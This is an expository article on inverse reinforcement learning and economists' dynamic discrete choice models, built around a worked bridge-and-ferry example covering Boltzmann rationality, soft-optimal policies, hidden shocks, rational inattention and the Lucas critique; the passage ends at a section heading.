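# Inferring an agent's reward function from noisy behaviour

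## What the observer sees and what must be inferred

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. IRL infers the reward from the behaviour. Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice estimation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields began separately and arrived at similar mathematics.

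Inferring a reward function from behaviour is hard because real agents are inconsistent. A person facing what looks like the same choice can take one option on Monday and another on Tuesday, sometimes by mistake and sometimes for reasons the observer has no record of.

A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. Every morning an agent chooses between a bridge to town X, where it receives a reward of 2, and a ferry to town Y, where it receives a reward of 1. An observer logs the trips for 100 mornings, during which the agent takes the bridge 73 times and the ferry 27 times. The observer wants to recover the rewards, but the log records only the trips.

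### The junction as a Markov decision process

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the current situation fully enough that knowing the past wouldn't help predict what comes next. The states in the example are the junction, town X and town Y. At the junction the agent has two actions, bridge and ferry. In either town the day's trip is over and the agent receives no further reward.

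The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Here the bridge always leads to X and the ferry always leads to Y, so every probability is 0 or 1. If fog turned the ferry back one morning in ten, the ferry would lead to Y with probability 0.9 and back to the junction with probability 0.1.

The reward function R(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. At the junction, this is 2 for the bridge and 1 for the ferry. A reward can also attach to a state alone or to a transition from one state to the next (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The choice matters little while the transition probabilities stay fixed, since one can average a transition's reward over the possible next states (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).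 On the foggy river, where the agent is rewarded only for arriving in Y, the ferry's reward would be 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps from now has weight γᵗ.

A policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state. From the log, we can estimate a policy of 0.73 for the bridge and 0.27 for the ferry. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. If the agent takes the bridge with probability p, the value of the junction is 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p. This is 1.73 for the estimated policy and 2 for an agent that always takes the bridge.

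The Q-value of an action is the reward for taking it now plus the discounted value of what follows. For an agent that will choose as well as possible from then on, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. In a finite MDP the equation has exactly one solution. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value. At the junction nothing follows the trip, so the Q-values equal the payoffs, 2 and 1, and the optimal policy always takes the bridge.

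In general, an action's Q-value differs from its immediate reward. Suppose that an agent in Y could travel the next day to a market that pays 2. The ferry's Q-value would rise to 1 + 2γ while the bridge's stayed at 2, so any agent with γ above one half would do better to take the ferry. An observer who watched such an agent board the ferry every morning would be wrong to conclude that Y itself pays more than X. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of the subject.

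### The inference problem

IRL starts with an MDP whose reward has been removed. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the remaining states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor the "environment". In Arora and Doshi's formulation, the observer has the environment and a set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, and must find the reward function that best explains the trajectories. The formulation doesn't define "best explains", and methods differ mainly in the criterion they use. They also differ in the form they allow the reward to take. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a city-scale version of the junction problem, in which an expert supplies example routes and the learner adjusts the parameters of a reward function until the function accounts for them.

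Cao and colleagues split the task into two parts, the first of which is ordinary statistics. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which it takes each action converges on its policy, and a similar count recovers the transition probabilities. After enough mornings, the observer knows to any precision how often this agent takes the bridge. The second part is to infer which reward produced that policy. More mornings do not help here, because even with an endless log the observer has only a policy and an environment to reason from.

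Even this much depends on assumptions about what the observer knows. In the standard problem, the log records states and actions without error. The agent's beliefs about the transitions are also usually assumed to match the real ones, a condition economists call rational expectations. If the agent wrongly believed that the ferry goes to X, its ferry trips would be evidence that it likes X, but an observer with an accurate map would conclude the opposite.

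The observer is also passive. It cannot ask the agent which town pays more, and it cannot close the bridge for a week or raise the ferry fare to see how the agent responds. Many applications have the same restriction. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car about to merge onto a congested freeway, which has to model the preferences of the driver already in the lane but cannot question that driver or run experiments.

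An observer who can only watch an agent learns less about its reward than one who can also run experiments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites a result that an observer who can design a sequence of tasks for a fully rational human can identify that human's reward. Rawat and Rust describe it as a luxury to be able to run experiments and watch behaviour change from one environment to another. A passive observer also gets no help from the agent, which acts to earn its reward rather than to reveal it. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence, but showing it by example means making coffee at that time several days in a row.

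### Where the problem came from

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the question for control engineering before it had its present name. He sought every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a fixed rule that sets a machine's controls from its measured state, and a performance index acts as a cost, or a reward with its sign reversed. Kalman gave a complete analysis of a narrow case, a linear system with a quadratic cost and a single control variable. In this case, a stable control law is optimal for some such cost only if it passes a test on its return difference, a quantity that describes how well feedback damps variations in a system's components. Some stable laws fail the test, so no such cost makes them optimal.

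Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. McFadden's 1973 work on random utility dealt with single choices among separate options, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. Cao and colleagues mention two other studies from the 1970s. Keeney and Raiffa (1976) looked for the proper ordering of outcomes when each action has an immediate result. Sargent (1978) studied a dynamic version of the problem, using a record of labour demand over time.

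Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) brought the question into machine learning. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. One use Russell foresaw was modelling human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write the reward down in advance.

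Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two are for an observer who knows the entire policy, and the third is for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. All three assume that the observed behaviour is optimal.

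### Why perfect optimality fails

Some premise of this kind is unavoidable because a reward alone predicts no behaviour. As Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, every IRL method therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule by which a reward gives rise to a policy. The simplest such rule is perfect optimality, under which the agent always takes an action with the highest Q-value. It also needs no theory of error. At the junction, this rule fails in one of two ways, depending on the log.

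Suppose first that the agent used the bridge on all 100 mornings. Payoffs of 2 for the bridge and 1 for the ferry explain this perfectly. So do 4 and 2, since doubling every reward changes no decision, and so do 2 and −50. Any pair works as long as the bridge's payoff is at least as large as the ferry's. In the extreme case, every action in every state earns the same reward c. Every Q-value then equals c/(1 − γ), so all actions tie for best and every policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits the all-bridge log, but it would fit an all-ferry log or any other log equally well. Since no data could count against it, this hypothesis is of no use to an observer trying to learn from data.

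The name for this surplus of solutions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is degeneracy, and the remedy there is a heuristic: among all the rewards that fit, prefer one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its rivals. This does get rid of the constant reward, which separates nothing. Whether it finds the true reward is another matter. With payoffs confined to the range from −2 to 2, the widest separation at the junction comes from giving the bridge 2 and the ferry −2. The observer would conclude that the agent dreads town Y, when in truth the agent merely earns a little less there. The size of the gap came from the range that the observer chose, and nothing in the log supports it. (How much ambiguity remains once choices are noisy is a separate question, with a better answer.)

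The actual log has 73 bridge trips and 27 ferry trips. A perfectly optimal agent that earns 2 by bridge and 1 by ferry never takes the ferry, so an observer who assumes perfect optimality must reject these payoffs, even though they are the true ones. The observer must also reject every other pair of unequal payoffs, because whichever option is worse, the agent has taken it at least once. The only remaining possibility is that the bridge and the ferry are worth exactly the same. Even one ferry trip in ten thousand mornings would lead to this conclusion.

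Rawat and Rust call the difficulty statistical degeneracy. Optimal policies are almost always deterministic, but in real data different people in the same recorded state generally make different choices, "something the model cannot explain". Indifference does not explain this either. An indifferent agent may split its trips in any proportion, so a split of 73 to 27 is possible but no more expected than 50 to 50 or 5 to 95. The observer ends up concluding that the agent does not care where it goes, even though nearly three in four of its recorded trips were to the better-paying town.

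Both failures occur because a perfect maximiser responds only to the order of the Q-values, so an observer can infer from its behaviour which option is better but not by how much. Cao and colleagues observe that the optimal action does not vary smoothly with the reward. For example, raising the ferry's payoff from 1 to 1.99 changes no trips, but raising it to 2.01 changes them all.

Removing the 27 ferry trips from the log as slips does not rescue the assumption of perfect optimality. The remaining 73 trips fit every reward that ranks the bridge level with the ferry or above it, including the constant reward, so the first failure recurs. The observer would also need a reason to remove the ferry trips and keep the bridge trips. A natural reason is that the rarer choice is the mistake, but that is a claim about how often this agent errs and in which direction, and perfect optimality rules out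 errors altogether. The observer needs a behavioural model that gives the worse option some probability, and a smaller one the worse it is.

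## How a fixed reward can produce behaviour that looks random

### Boltzmann rationality

The best-known behavioural model of this kind is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q-value):

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum is over all the actions a′ available in state s, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Machine learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. The Q-values solve the Bellman equation, just as they would for a perfect maximiser. The only difference is that the agent no longer always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

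The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the agent favours options with higher Q-values. At the junction, the Q-values are 2 for the bridge and 1 for the ferry. With β = 1, the bridge has a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and the ferry a weight of e ≈ 2.72, so the agent takes the bridge with probability 7.39/10.11, or 73.1% of the time. This matches the observer's log, although the reward never changes. With β = 0, both weights are 1 and the agent takes each route half the time. The bridge's share rises to 88.1% with β = 2 and 99.3% with β = 5.

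Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives a simple relation:

log [π(bridge) / π(ferry)] = β × [Q(bridge) − Q(ferry)]

The size of the gap between the payoffs can therefore be estimated from how often the agent takes each route, which was impossible with a perfect maximiser. Raising the ferry's payoff from 1 to 1.99 now lowers the bridge's share from 73.1% to 50.2%, and a further rise to 2.01 lowers it only to 49.8%. The agent also makes large mistakes much less often than small ones. If town Y's payoff were −50, an agent with β = 1 would take the ferry less than once in 10²² mornings, so 27 ferry trips in the log rule out that payoff.

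### The soft-optimal policy

A Boltzmann-rational agent plans inconsistently when one choice leads to another. It chooses noisily at every step, but its Q-values assume that it will choose perfectly from the next step on. The main alternative is the soft-optimal policy, under which the agent plans for its own randomness and includes that randomness in what it maximises. Maximum causal entropy IRL is based on this policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

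Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of R(s, a) + (1/β) × H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choice of action is. Entropy is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for an agent that tosses a fair coin between two actions. A small β gives entropy a large weight relative to reward, and this weight shrinks towards zero as β grows.

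The policy follows in a few steps, which Cao and colleagues set out in full. In state s the agent must choose a probability m(a) for each action so as to maximise

Σ m(a) × [Q(s, a) − (1/β) log m(a)]

At the best choice of probabilities, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This happens only if the quantity in square brackets is the same for every action. Call that common value V(s). Rearranging gives m(a) = exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]), which is a softmax again, and since the probabilities must add up to 1,

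V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

The Q-values in these formulas are "soft" ones, because they look ahead to V rather than to the value of perfect play:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The last two lines together make up the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in replacing the maximum over the next actions with a logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With n actions, this soft maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most (1/β) log n, so it approaches the true maximum as β grows. The equation has exactly one solution. Skalse and Abate point out that the soft-optimal policy is therefore unique, whereas a perfect maximiser with tied options has many optimal policies.

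At the junction, with β = 1, always taking the bridge gives a reward of 2 and no entropy, for a total of 2. Choosing either route with equal probability gives 1.5 + 0.69 = 2.19. Taking the bridge 73.1% of the time gives 1.73 + 0.58 = 2.31, the highest possible total. So the soft-optimal agent and the Boltzmann-rational agent behave identically when there is a single choice with nothing after it.

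They part as soon as there is something after it. Suppose that town X has two cafés where the agent can end its trip. They are equally good and add nothing to the 2 that the agent has already earned. Town Y has only one. Let γ be so close to 1 that discounting makes no visible difference. The Boltzmann-rational agent values the best café in X at 0, so the bridge's Q-value is still 2 and its share is still 73.1%. For the soft-optimal agent, the choice between two cafés is worth log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69. The bridge's soft Q-value rises to 2.69 and its share to 84.5%. (With γ = 0.9 the bonus shrinks a little and the share is 83.5%.)

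The effect can reverse the agent's apparent preference. If Y has three cafés and X only one, the ferry's soft Q-value becomes 1 + log 3 ≈ 2.10, slightly more than the bridge's 2, so the soft-optimal agent takes the ferry on 52.5% of mornings. An observer who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that Y gives more reward than X.

The 84.5% is easier to understand by counting whole routes. If actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting, a soft-optimal agent follows each route with probability proportional to exp(β × total reward). Two routes are worth 2 and one is worth 1, so with β = 1 the agent takes one of the routes worth 2 with probability 2e²/(2e² + e) = 0.845. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on a single distribution of this kind over entire decision sequences.

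### Optimal choices that look random from outside

Economists reached the same formulas without assuming that people make mistakes or enjoy randomness. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher had to decide whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust had about ten years of odometer readings and repair records for 162 buses.

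If mileage alone describes the state of an engine, the optimal policy is to replace the engine once it reaches a certain mileage, and never before. Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, which no single threshold can explain. Analysts commonly handled such variation by computing the optimal action and adding a random error to it. Rust objected that this is contradictory, because the analyst assumes that the agent optimises when deriving the model, then assumes that the agent randomly fails to optimise when fitting it. In Rust's view, the error term makes sense only as a part of the state that the agent sees but the statistician does not. For example, Zurcher might have heard an engine knock that was not recorded.

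In the junction example, suppose that each crossing has a hidden payoff, or shock, that changes daily. One morning there is a queue on the bridge, worth −0.4, and a friend on the ferry, worth 0.9. The agent compares 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 for the bridge with 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the ferry and takes the ferry. This is its best action, but the observer knows only the figures 2 and 1 and so sees the agent travel to the worse town.

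How often this happens depends on the distribution of the shocks. Rust used the Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme value distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With β = 1, and apart from a constant that shifts all shocks equally, the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Say the bridge's shock is x. The agent takes the bridge if the ferry's shock is below x + 1, which has probability exp(−e⁻ˣ⁻¹). Multiplying by the density of x, which is e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ), and integrating over all x gives

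∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ × (1 + e⁻¹)) dx = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731

The substitution u = e⁻ˣ makes the integral elementary. With more options, the term 1 + e⁻¹ becomes a sum of exp(Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)) over all the actions a′, and the result is the softmax. For other values of β, the shocks have a spread proportional to 1/β, so a large β means the hidden payoffs are small compared with the visible ones.

The soft Bellman equation follows from the same assumption. An agent that will see tomorrow's shocks before it chooses can expect to collect the largest sum of Q-value and shock among its actions. For Gumbel shocks with a mean of zero, the expected value of that maximum is exactly (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)). Rawat and Rust show that the entropy bonus in the soft-optimal model equals the average hidden payoff that the agent collects from the actions it chooses. At the junction, the chosen crossing's shock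 averages 0.31 on bridge mornings and 1.31 on ferry mornings. Adding each crossing's Q-value gives the same average total, 2.31, for both. The agent rarely takes the ferry because it does so only when the ferry's shock exceeds the bridge's by enough to make up for the ferry's lower Q-value.

Hidden shocks also make the extra trips to the town with two cafés sensible. If each café has good and bad days that the agent can check on arrival, a town with two cafés is worth more than a town with one. The Boltzmann-rational agent, by contrast, behaves as if it responds to current shocks but never anticipates future ones.

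This derivation depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the random payoffs, or shocks, follow the extreme value distribution. Shocks that are independent across options produce the softmax only if they do, and Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, see no clear economic or psychological reason why they should. Rawat and Rust defend the choice on computational grounds, since other natural candidates, such as normally distributed shocks, give no closed formula. The second assumption, which Rust called conditional independence, is that once the observer knows the current state, past shocks carry no further information about present ones, and that shocks don't affect how the visible state evolves. This is hard to believe when the shock is a knocking engine, which will probably still knock next month. Rust admitted that the assumption was strong and adopted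 it because it spares the analyst from solving for values over every possible combination of shocks. Simulation methods can relax both assumptions but require much more computation.

### What the ferry trips mean

Mistakes, hidden payoffs and a liking for randomness all produce a bridge share of 73.1%, but the ferry trips harm the agent only if they are mistakes. Suppose a helper closes the ferry permanently. If the ferry trips were mistakes, the agent's average reward rises from 1.73 to 2. If the agent took the ferry for hidden payoffs, its average reward falls from 2.31 to 2. If the agent values randomness, its average reward plus entropy also falls from 2.31 to 2, because it gains 0.27 in reward but loses 0.58 in entropy. The helper cannot tell from the log which of these will happen.

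The liking for randomness is the hardest of these to take literally. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policy, since in economic models a person values a policy only for the rewards it brings. Cao and colleagues introduce the entropy bonus because it makes behaviour vary smoothly with the reward and encourages exploration. These are good reasons for an analyst or a machine that is still learning, but they don't explain why a commuter would want to be unpredictable.

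Skalse and Abate offer a defence based on limited ability. A traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections that could go wrong. Someone who knows their own limits may choose the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that tolerate mistakes. The bonus favours places where many options are nearly as good as the best one, but it does not penalise places for having dangerous options. Suppose that town X had one café and also an open manhole worth −10. An agent worried about slips should value X less because of the manhole. But the manhole slightly raises X's soft value, from 0 to log(1 + e⁻¹⁰), because every extra option adds a positive term to the sum.

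Another possibility is that choices are imprecise because finding out which option is better takes effort. Hébert and Woodford accept that random-looking choices in experiments could reflect preferences that really vary, but think it is often more sensible to regard the choices as imprecise. The agent in Matějka and McKay's model starts with a prior, meaning a set of beliefs about what each option might pay. Before choosing, it can investigate in any way it likes. Learning costs λ for each unit of uncertainty it removes, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. This amounts to a fixed price per yes-or-no question. The agent then takes the option that looks best. If it investigates in the most profitable way, its choice probabilities are

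P(i) = p(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ p(j) exp(v(j)/λ)

Here v(i) is the reward from option i on this occasion, and p(i) is how often the agent chooses i on average across all the occasions its prior allows for. 1/λ takes the place of β. If the prior does not distinguish between the options, the weights p(i) are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary softmax.

This applies to the junction only if the payoffs vary. Suppose that each morning either the ferry or the bridge is worth 2, with equal probability, and the other is worth 1. With λ = 1, the agent takes the better crossing 73.1% of the time. It could choose correctly more often by checking more thoroughly, but the extra effort would outweigh the gain in payoff. Taking the worse crossing is still a real error, but closing one crossing would reduce the agent's average payoff, net of the effort of checking, from 1.62 to 1.50.

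Beliefs matter more when the prior favours one crossing. If the agent knows that the bridge is better on 64% of mornings, the formula predicts that it will take the bridge about 92% of the time when the bridge is better and about 60% of the time when it is worse. An observer who fitted a plain softmax only to the mornings when the bridge is worse would conclude that the agent prefers the worse crossing. If the bridge is better on at least 73.1% of mornings, checking is no longer worthwhile, and the agent takes the bridge every day without looking.

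The payoffs at the original junction never change, so an agent that has been to both towns dozens of times has little left to find out. The effort of gathering information can therefore hardly explain its twenty-seventh ferry trip. Rawat and Rust make the related point that Matějka and McKay's model covers a single choice, and that modelling repeated choices would require tracking the agent's beliefs as it learns. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) extends the theory to an agent that repeatedly gathers information about a changing state. The resulting choice rule looks like the hidden-shock model with a bias towards a default that does not depend on the actual state. It fits choice data equally well but predicts different behaviour if circumstances change.

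Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, found a similar overlap for single choices. For any one prior, and with a suitable measure of information cost, a costly-information model can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random shocks to the payoffs. Telling the two explanations apart requires a change in the agent's beliefs or options. Matějka and McKay describe an example in which an agent chooses between a safe option worth ½ and a risky one worth 0 in a bad state and 1 in a good state. If the bad state is likely enough, the agent takes the safe option without investigating. If it is also offered a third option that pays a large sum in the bad state and loses the same sum in the good one, finding out the state becomes worthwhile. An agent that learns the state is good may well take the risky option. Adding the third option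 has then raised the probability of choosing the risky one from zero, which no model with random payoffs allows. A passive observer at the junction has to wait for such a change to occur.

### Identical options

Changing the list of options also exposes a weakness in the softmax. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from an axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The economist Gérard Debreu objected the following year. In the now standard version of the objection, a traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. Luce's axiom gives each of the three vehicles a probability of one third, although a traveller who does not care about colour has no reason to take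 the train less often.

The same thing happens at the junction if a painted line divides the bridge into two identical lanes that are listed as separate actions. With β = 1, the weights are now e², e² and e, so the bridge's total share rises from 73.1% to 84.5% and the ferry's falls from 26.9% to 15.5%, even though the rewards haven't changed.

This is the same 84.5% as with the two cafés, because the sum is the same. But the Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour depends on how the observer sets up the MDP. If the agent chooses a lane at the junction, it takes the bridge 84.5% of the time. If it first turns onto the bridge and only then chooses a lane, it takes the bridge 73.1% of the time. The soft-optimal agent is more consistent, taking the bridge 84.5% of the time in both versions (when discounting is negligible), but it always counts the duplicate lane as an extra option.

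If Gumbel shocks represent hidden payoffs, making them independent is reasonable when the two lanes have separate traffic, since the agent then benefits from picking the faster one. It is an error when the lanes are alike in every way that matters to the agent, because they must then have the same shock. Two such lanes are no better than one, so the bridge's share stays at 73.1%. Costly information gives the same result. Matějka and McKay prove that an agent treats two options as one if it knows in advance that they always have the same payoff.

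Duplicates are more than a curiosity in robotics, where researchers often apply the softmax to whole trajectories instead of single actions. Possible trajectories form a continuum, so almost every one has near-copies, and some have many more than others. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few neighbours, while a path across open space has a great many. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a model that corrects for this. They named it LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". With β = 1, the probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to

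exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar it is to each available trajectory ξ′, including itself. Similarity is greatest between trajectories with the same features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and falls off along a bell curve as the features diverge. On a scale where identical options have a similarity of 1, each of the two lanes has a total of 2. Their weights become e²/2 each, and the bridge is back at 73.1%. If the lanes were only half similar, each total would be 1.5 and the bridge's share would be 78.4%, between the answers for one option and for two.

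Bobu and colleagues tested this on 77 people recruited online, who chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could choose between a path on the left and an equally long one on the right, and 47.5% went left. (A third path, through the obstacle, served to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention.) The other group had two more paths on the right, similar to the original one and just as long. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5% again. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one.

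This is good evidence that people do not count near-identical paths the way the Boltzmann model requires. It is weaker evidence for LESS, because the second group had only 37 people, too few to detect a modest error. The people who went right also favoured one of the three paths there, which neither model predicted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a feature they left out, such as distance from the obstacle, may have influenced the choice.

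The choice of model also affects what an observer infers. If a demonstrated path has many near-copies with similar rewards, the Boltzmann model gives it a low probability even under the true reward, so the observer learns too little from it and too much from a path with few near-copies. Bobu and colleagues used each model to simulate demonstrations under eight rewards, then tried to recover the rewards with both models. Inference was more accurate when the model matched the one that had generated the demonstrations, so LESS has an advantage only to the extent that real people choose as it predicts. LESS also needs the features that people use to judge similarity. It still did better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated demonstrators used two features that the observer lacked, but if people used a missing feature that distinguished every option, their choices could look Boltzmann-rational.

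In a last experiment, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. In one task they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. The arm could take too many paths to list, so the observer has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. With samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, the rewards inferred for the laptop task varied less from sample to sample under LESS than under the Boltzmann model. With 300 or 1,000 paths, the difference disappeared. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so the experiment could measure how consistent the inferences were but not whether they were right.

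## Why infer the reward instead of copying the behaviour

An observer who only wants to predict how often the agent will take the bridge next week doesn't need to know why it sometimes takes the ferry. The agent took the bridge on 73 of the last 100 mornings, so 73% is a sensible forecast whether or not the ferry trips were mistakes.

Behavioural cloning does the same thing on a larger scale. A program receives recorded pairs of states and actions and learns to predict the action from the state, much as a spam filter learns to predict a label from an email. The learned predictor is an estimate of the policy. The method needs no reward, discount factor or β, and it doesn't assume that the agent was trying to achieve anything. Rawat and Rust compare the choice between cloning and IRL to an old division in economics between reduced-form models, which summarise what people do, and structural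 models, which try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind it.

A copy is unreliable in states that the log doesn't cover. This was a weakness of ALVINN, a neural network from 1988 that learned to drive a van from a human driver's example. The human driver never strayed far from the path, so the recordings held no examples of how to get back to it, and a small steering error could put the van in a position the network hadn't learned to handle. One remedy is to let the copy drive, note where it ends up and ask the expert what to do there, but a passive observer can't ask the expert.

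### What a reward is good for

One argument for inferring the reward is that it can be a much shorter description of a task than the policy. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas a policy has to give a move for every position. Ng and Russell made this argument when they introduced IRL. But a reward is compact only if the observer restricts its form by assuming that it depends on a few features, such as travel time and price. At the junction, an unrestricted reward needs two numbers, one for each crossing, while the policy needs only one because the two shares add up to 1.

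An inferred reward can also produce better behaviour than the agent's own. A copy of the agent earns the same average of 1.73, while a planner that knows the payoffs takes the bridge every morning and earns 2. This is an improvement only if the agent's ferry trips were mistakes. Rawat and Rust point to chess programs that surpassed the best human players by playing against themselves, with only the result of each game as a reward. A task such as scrambling an egg has no ready-made reward of this kind, so IRL tries to recover one from demonstrations.

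Economists often want to know whether a change makes people better or worse off. A model that copies behaviour might show that fewer people take the ferry after a fare increase, but not how much the increase hurt them. Rawat and Rust write that structural models, unlike reduced-form models, can measure such effects on welfare and predict behaviour under conditions with no close precedent. The second ability is the most relevant to the junction.

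### Swapping the destinations

Suppose the observer makes up a reward by assigning each crossing the logarithm of its observed probability and a reward of zero to each town. With shares of 73.1% and 26.9%, the bridge gets −0.313 and the ferry −1.313. If β = 1, the softmax turns these numbers back into the shares, because e^(−0.313) = 0.731 and e^(−1.313) = 0.269, which add up to 1. The fit is perfect, and the same method would perfectly fit any other behaviour log in which both crossings appear.

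The same trick works in larger problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the logarithm of a soft-optimal agent's policy is always a reward that fits the policy exactly. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so with this reward the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. Because all states have the same value, the agent's choice depends only on the immediate rewards, which reproduce its policy. An observer who infers this reward has therefore only rewritten the policy in another notation. The paper's result is one case of a more general theorem by Cao and colleagues about rewards that produce the same policy.

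Now suppose that engineers reroute the bridge to Y and the ferry to X, and that the agent knows this. The true reward comes from the towns, so the bridge's Q-value is now 1 and the ferry's is 2, and the bridge's share falls to 26.9%. The log-probability reward fitted the old log just as well as the true reward did, but it is attached to the crossings, so it still predicts 73.1%.

The log-probability reward fails because it assigns its numbers to the crossings instead of the towns. The numbers themselves are fine, since each is the true payoff minus 2.313, which preserves the correct gap of 1. If the observer had assigned −0.313 to arriving in X and −1.313 to arriving in Y, the prediction after the swap would have been correct.

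But the log doesn't show whether the agent values reaching the towns or the crossings themselves. An agent that cared nothing for either town but enjoyed the view from the bridge could have made the same 73 bridge trips, and would keep making them after the swap. To predict what the agent will do after the swap, the observer needs some outside knowledge of what its reward depends on. Here it might be enough to know that people usually cross rivers to reach a place on the far bank.

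### The Lucas critique

Economists were debating this problem well before IRL had a name. In the 1970s, governments used large statistical models of the economy to make forecasts and compare policies. Many of these models implied that a country could reduce unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such a model could forecast well in the short run and still provide no useful information about a new policy. The model's equations summarise decisions people made under earlier expectations, and a new policy changes those expectations and therefore people's decisions. Estimating the equations more accurately doesn't help, because even equations that described past behaviour exactly may be wrong under the new policy.

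Household spending was Lucas's easiest example. Suppose a household spends 90% of its permanent income, which is the steady income worth as much as the income it expects to receive. It discounts at γ = 0.95 and forecasts future income from a weighted average of present and past income, with a weight of 30% on the present year. If its income unexpectedly rises by 100, its forecast for later years rises by only 30, because the increase might not last. Its permanent income rises by 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 30 = 33.5, and its spending by about 30. An analyst who has seen many such changes will estimate that each extra 100 of income raises spending by about 30 in the first year.

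The government then announces a permanent tax cut worth 100 a year, and the household believes it. Its permanent income rises by the full 100 and its spending by 90, three times the analyst's prediction. The household's preferences haven't changed, but its income now follows a different pattern, which a rule copied from the old data can't account for.

Lucas also found support in how forecasters worked. They rarely used the available data from before 1947, they kept re-estimating their equations, and they adjusted their forecasts to account for recent errors. These practices are sensible if people's decision rules drift over time, but make little sense if the equations describe a fixed structure.

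Cao and colleagues apply the same argument to IRL. A reward that reproduces an agent's behaviour in its present environment may not predict its behaviour in another, and the log-probability reward is an extreme example. The argument assumes that preferences stay the same when the environment changes. If the rerouting filled X with noisy crowds and the agent came to dislike X, even the agent's true reward from before the rerouting would give the wrong prediction.

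### Danish car taxes

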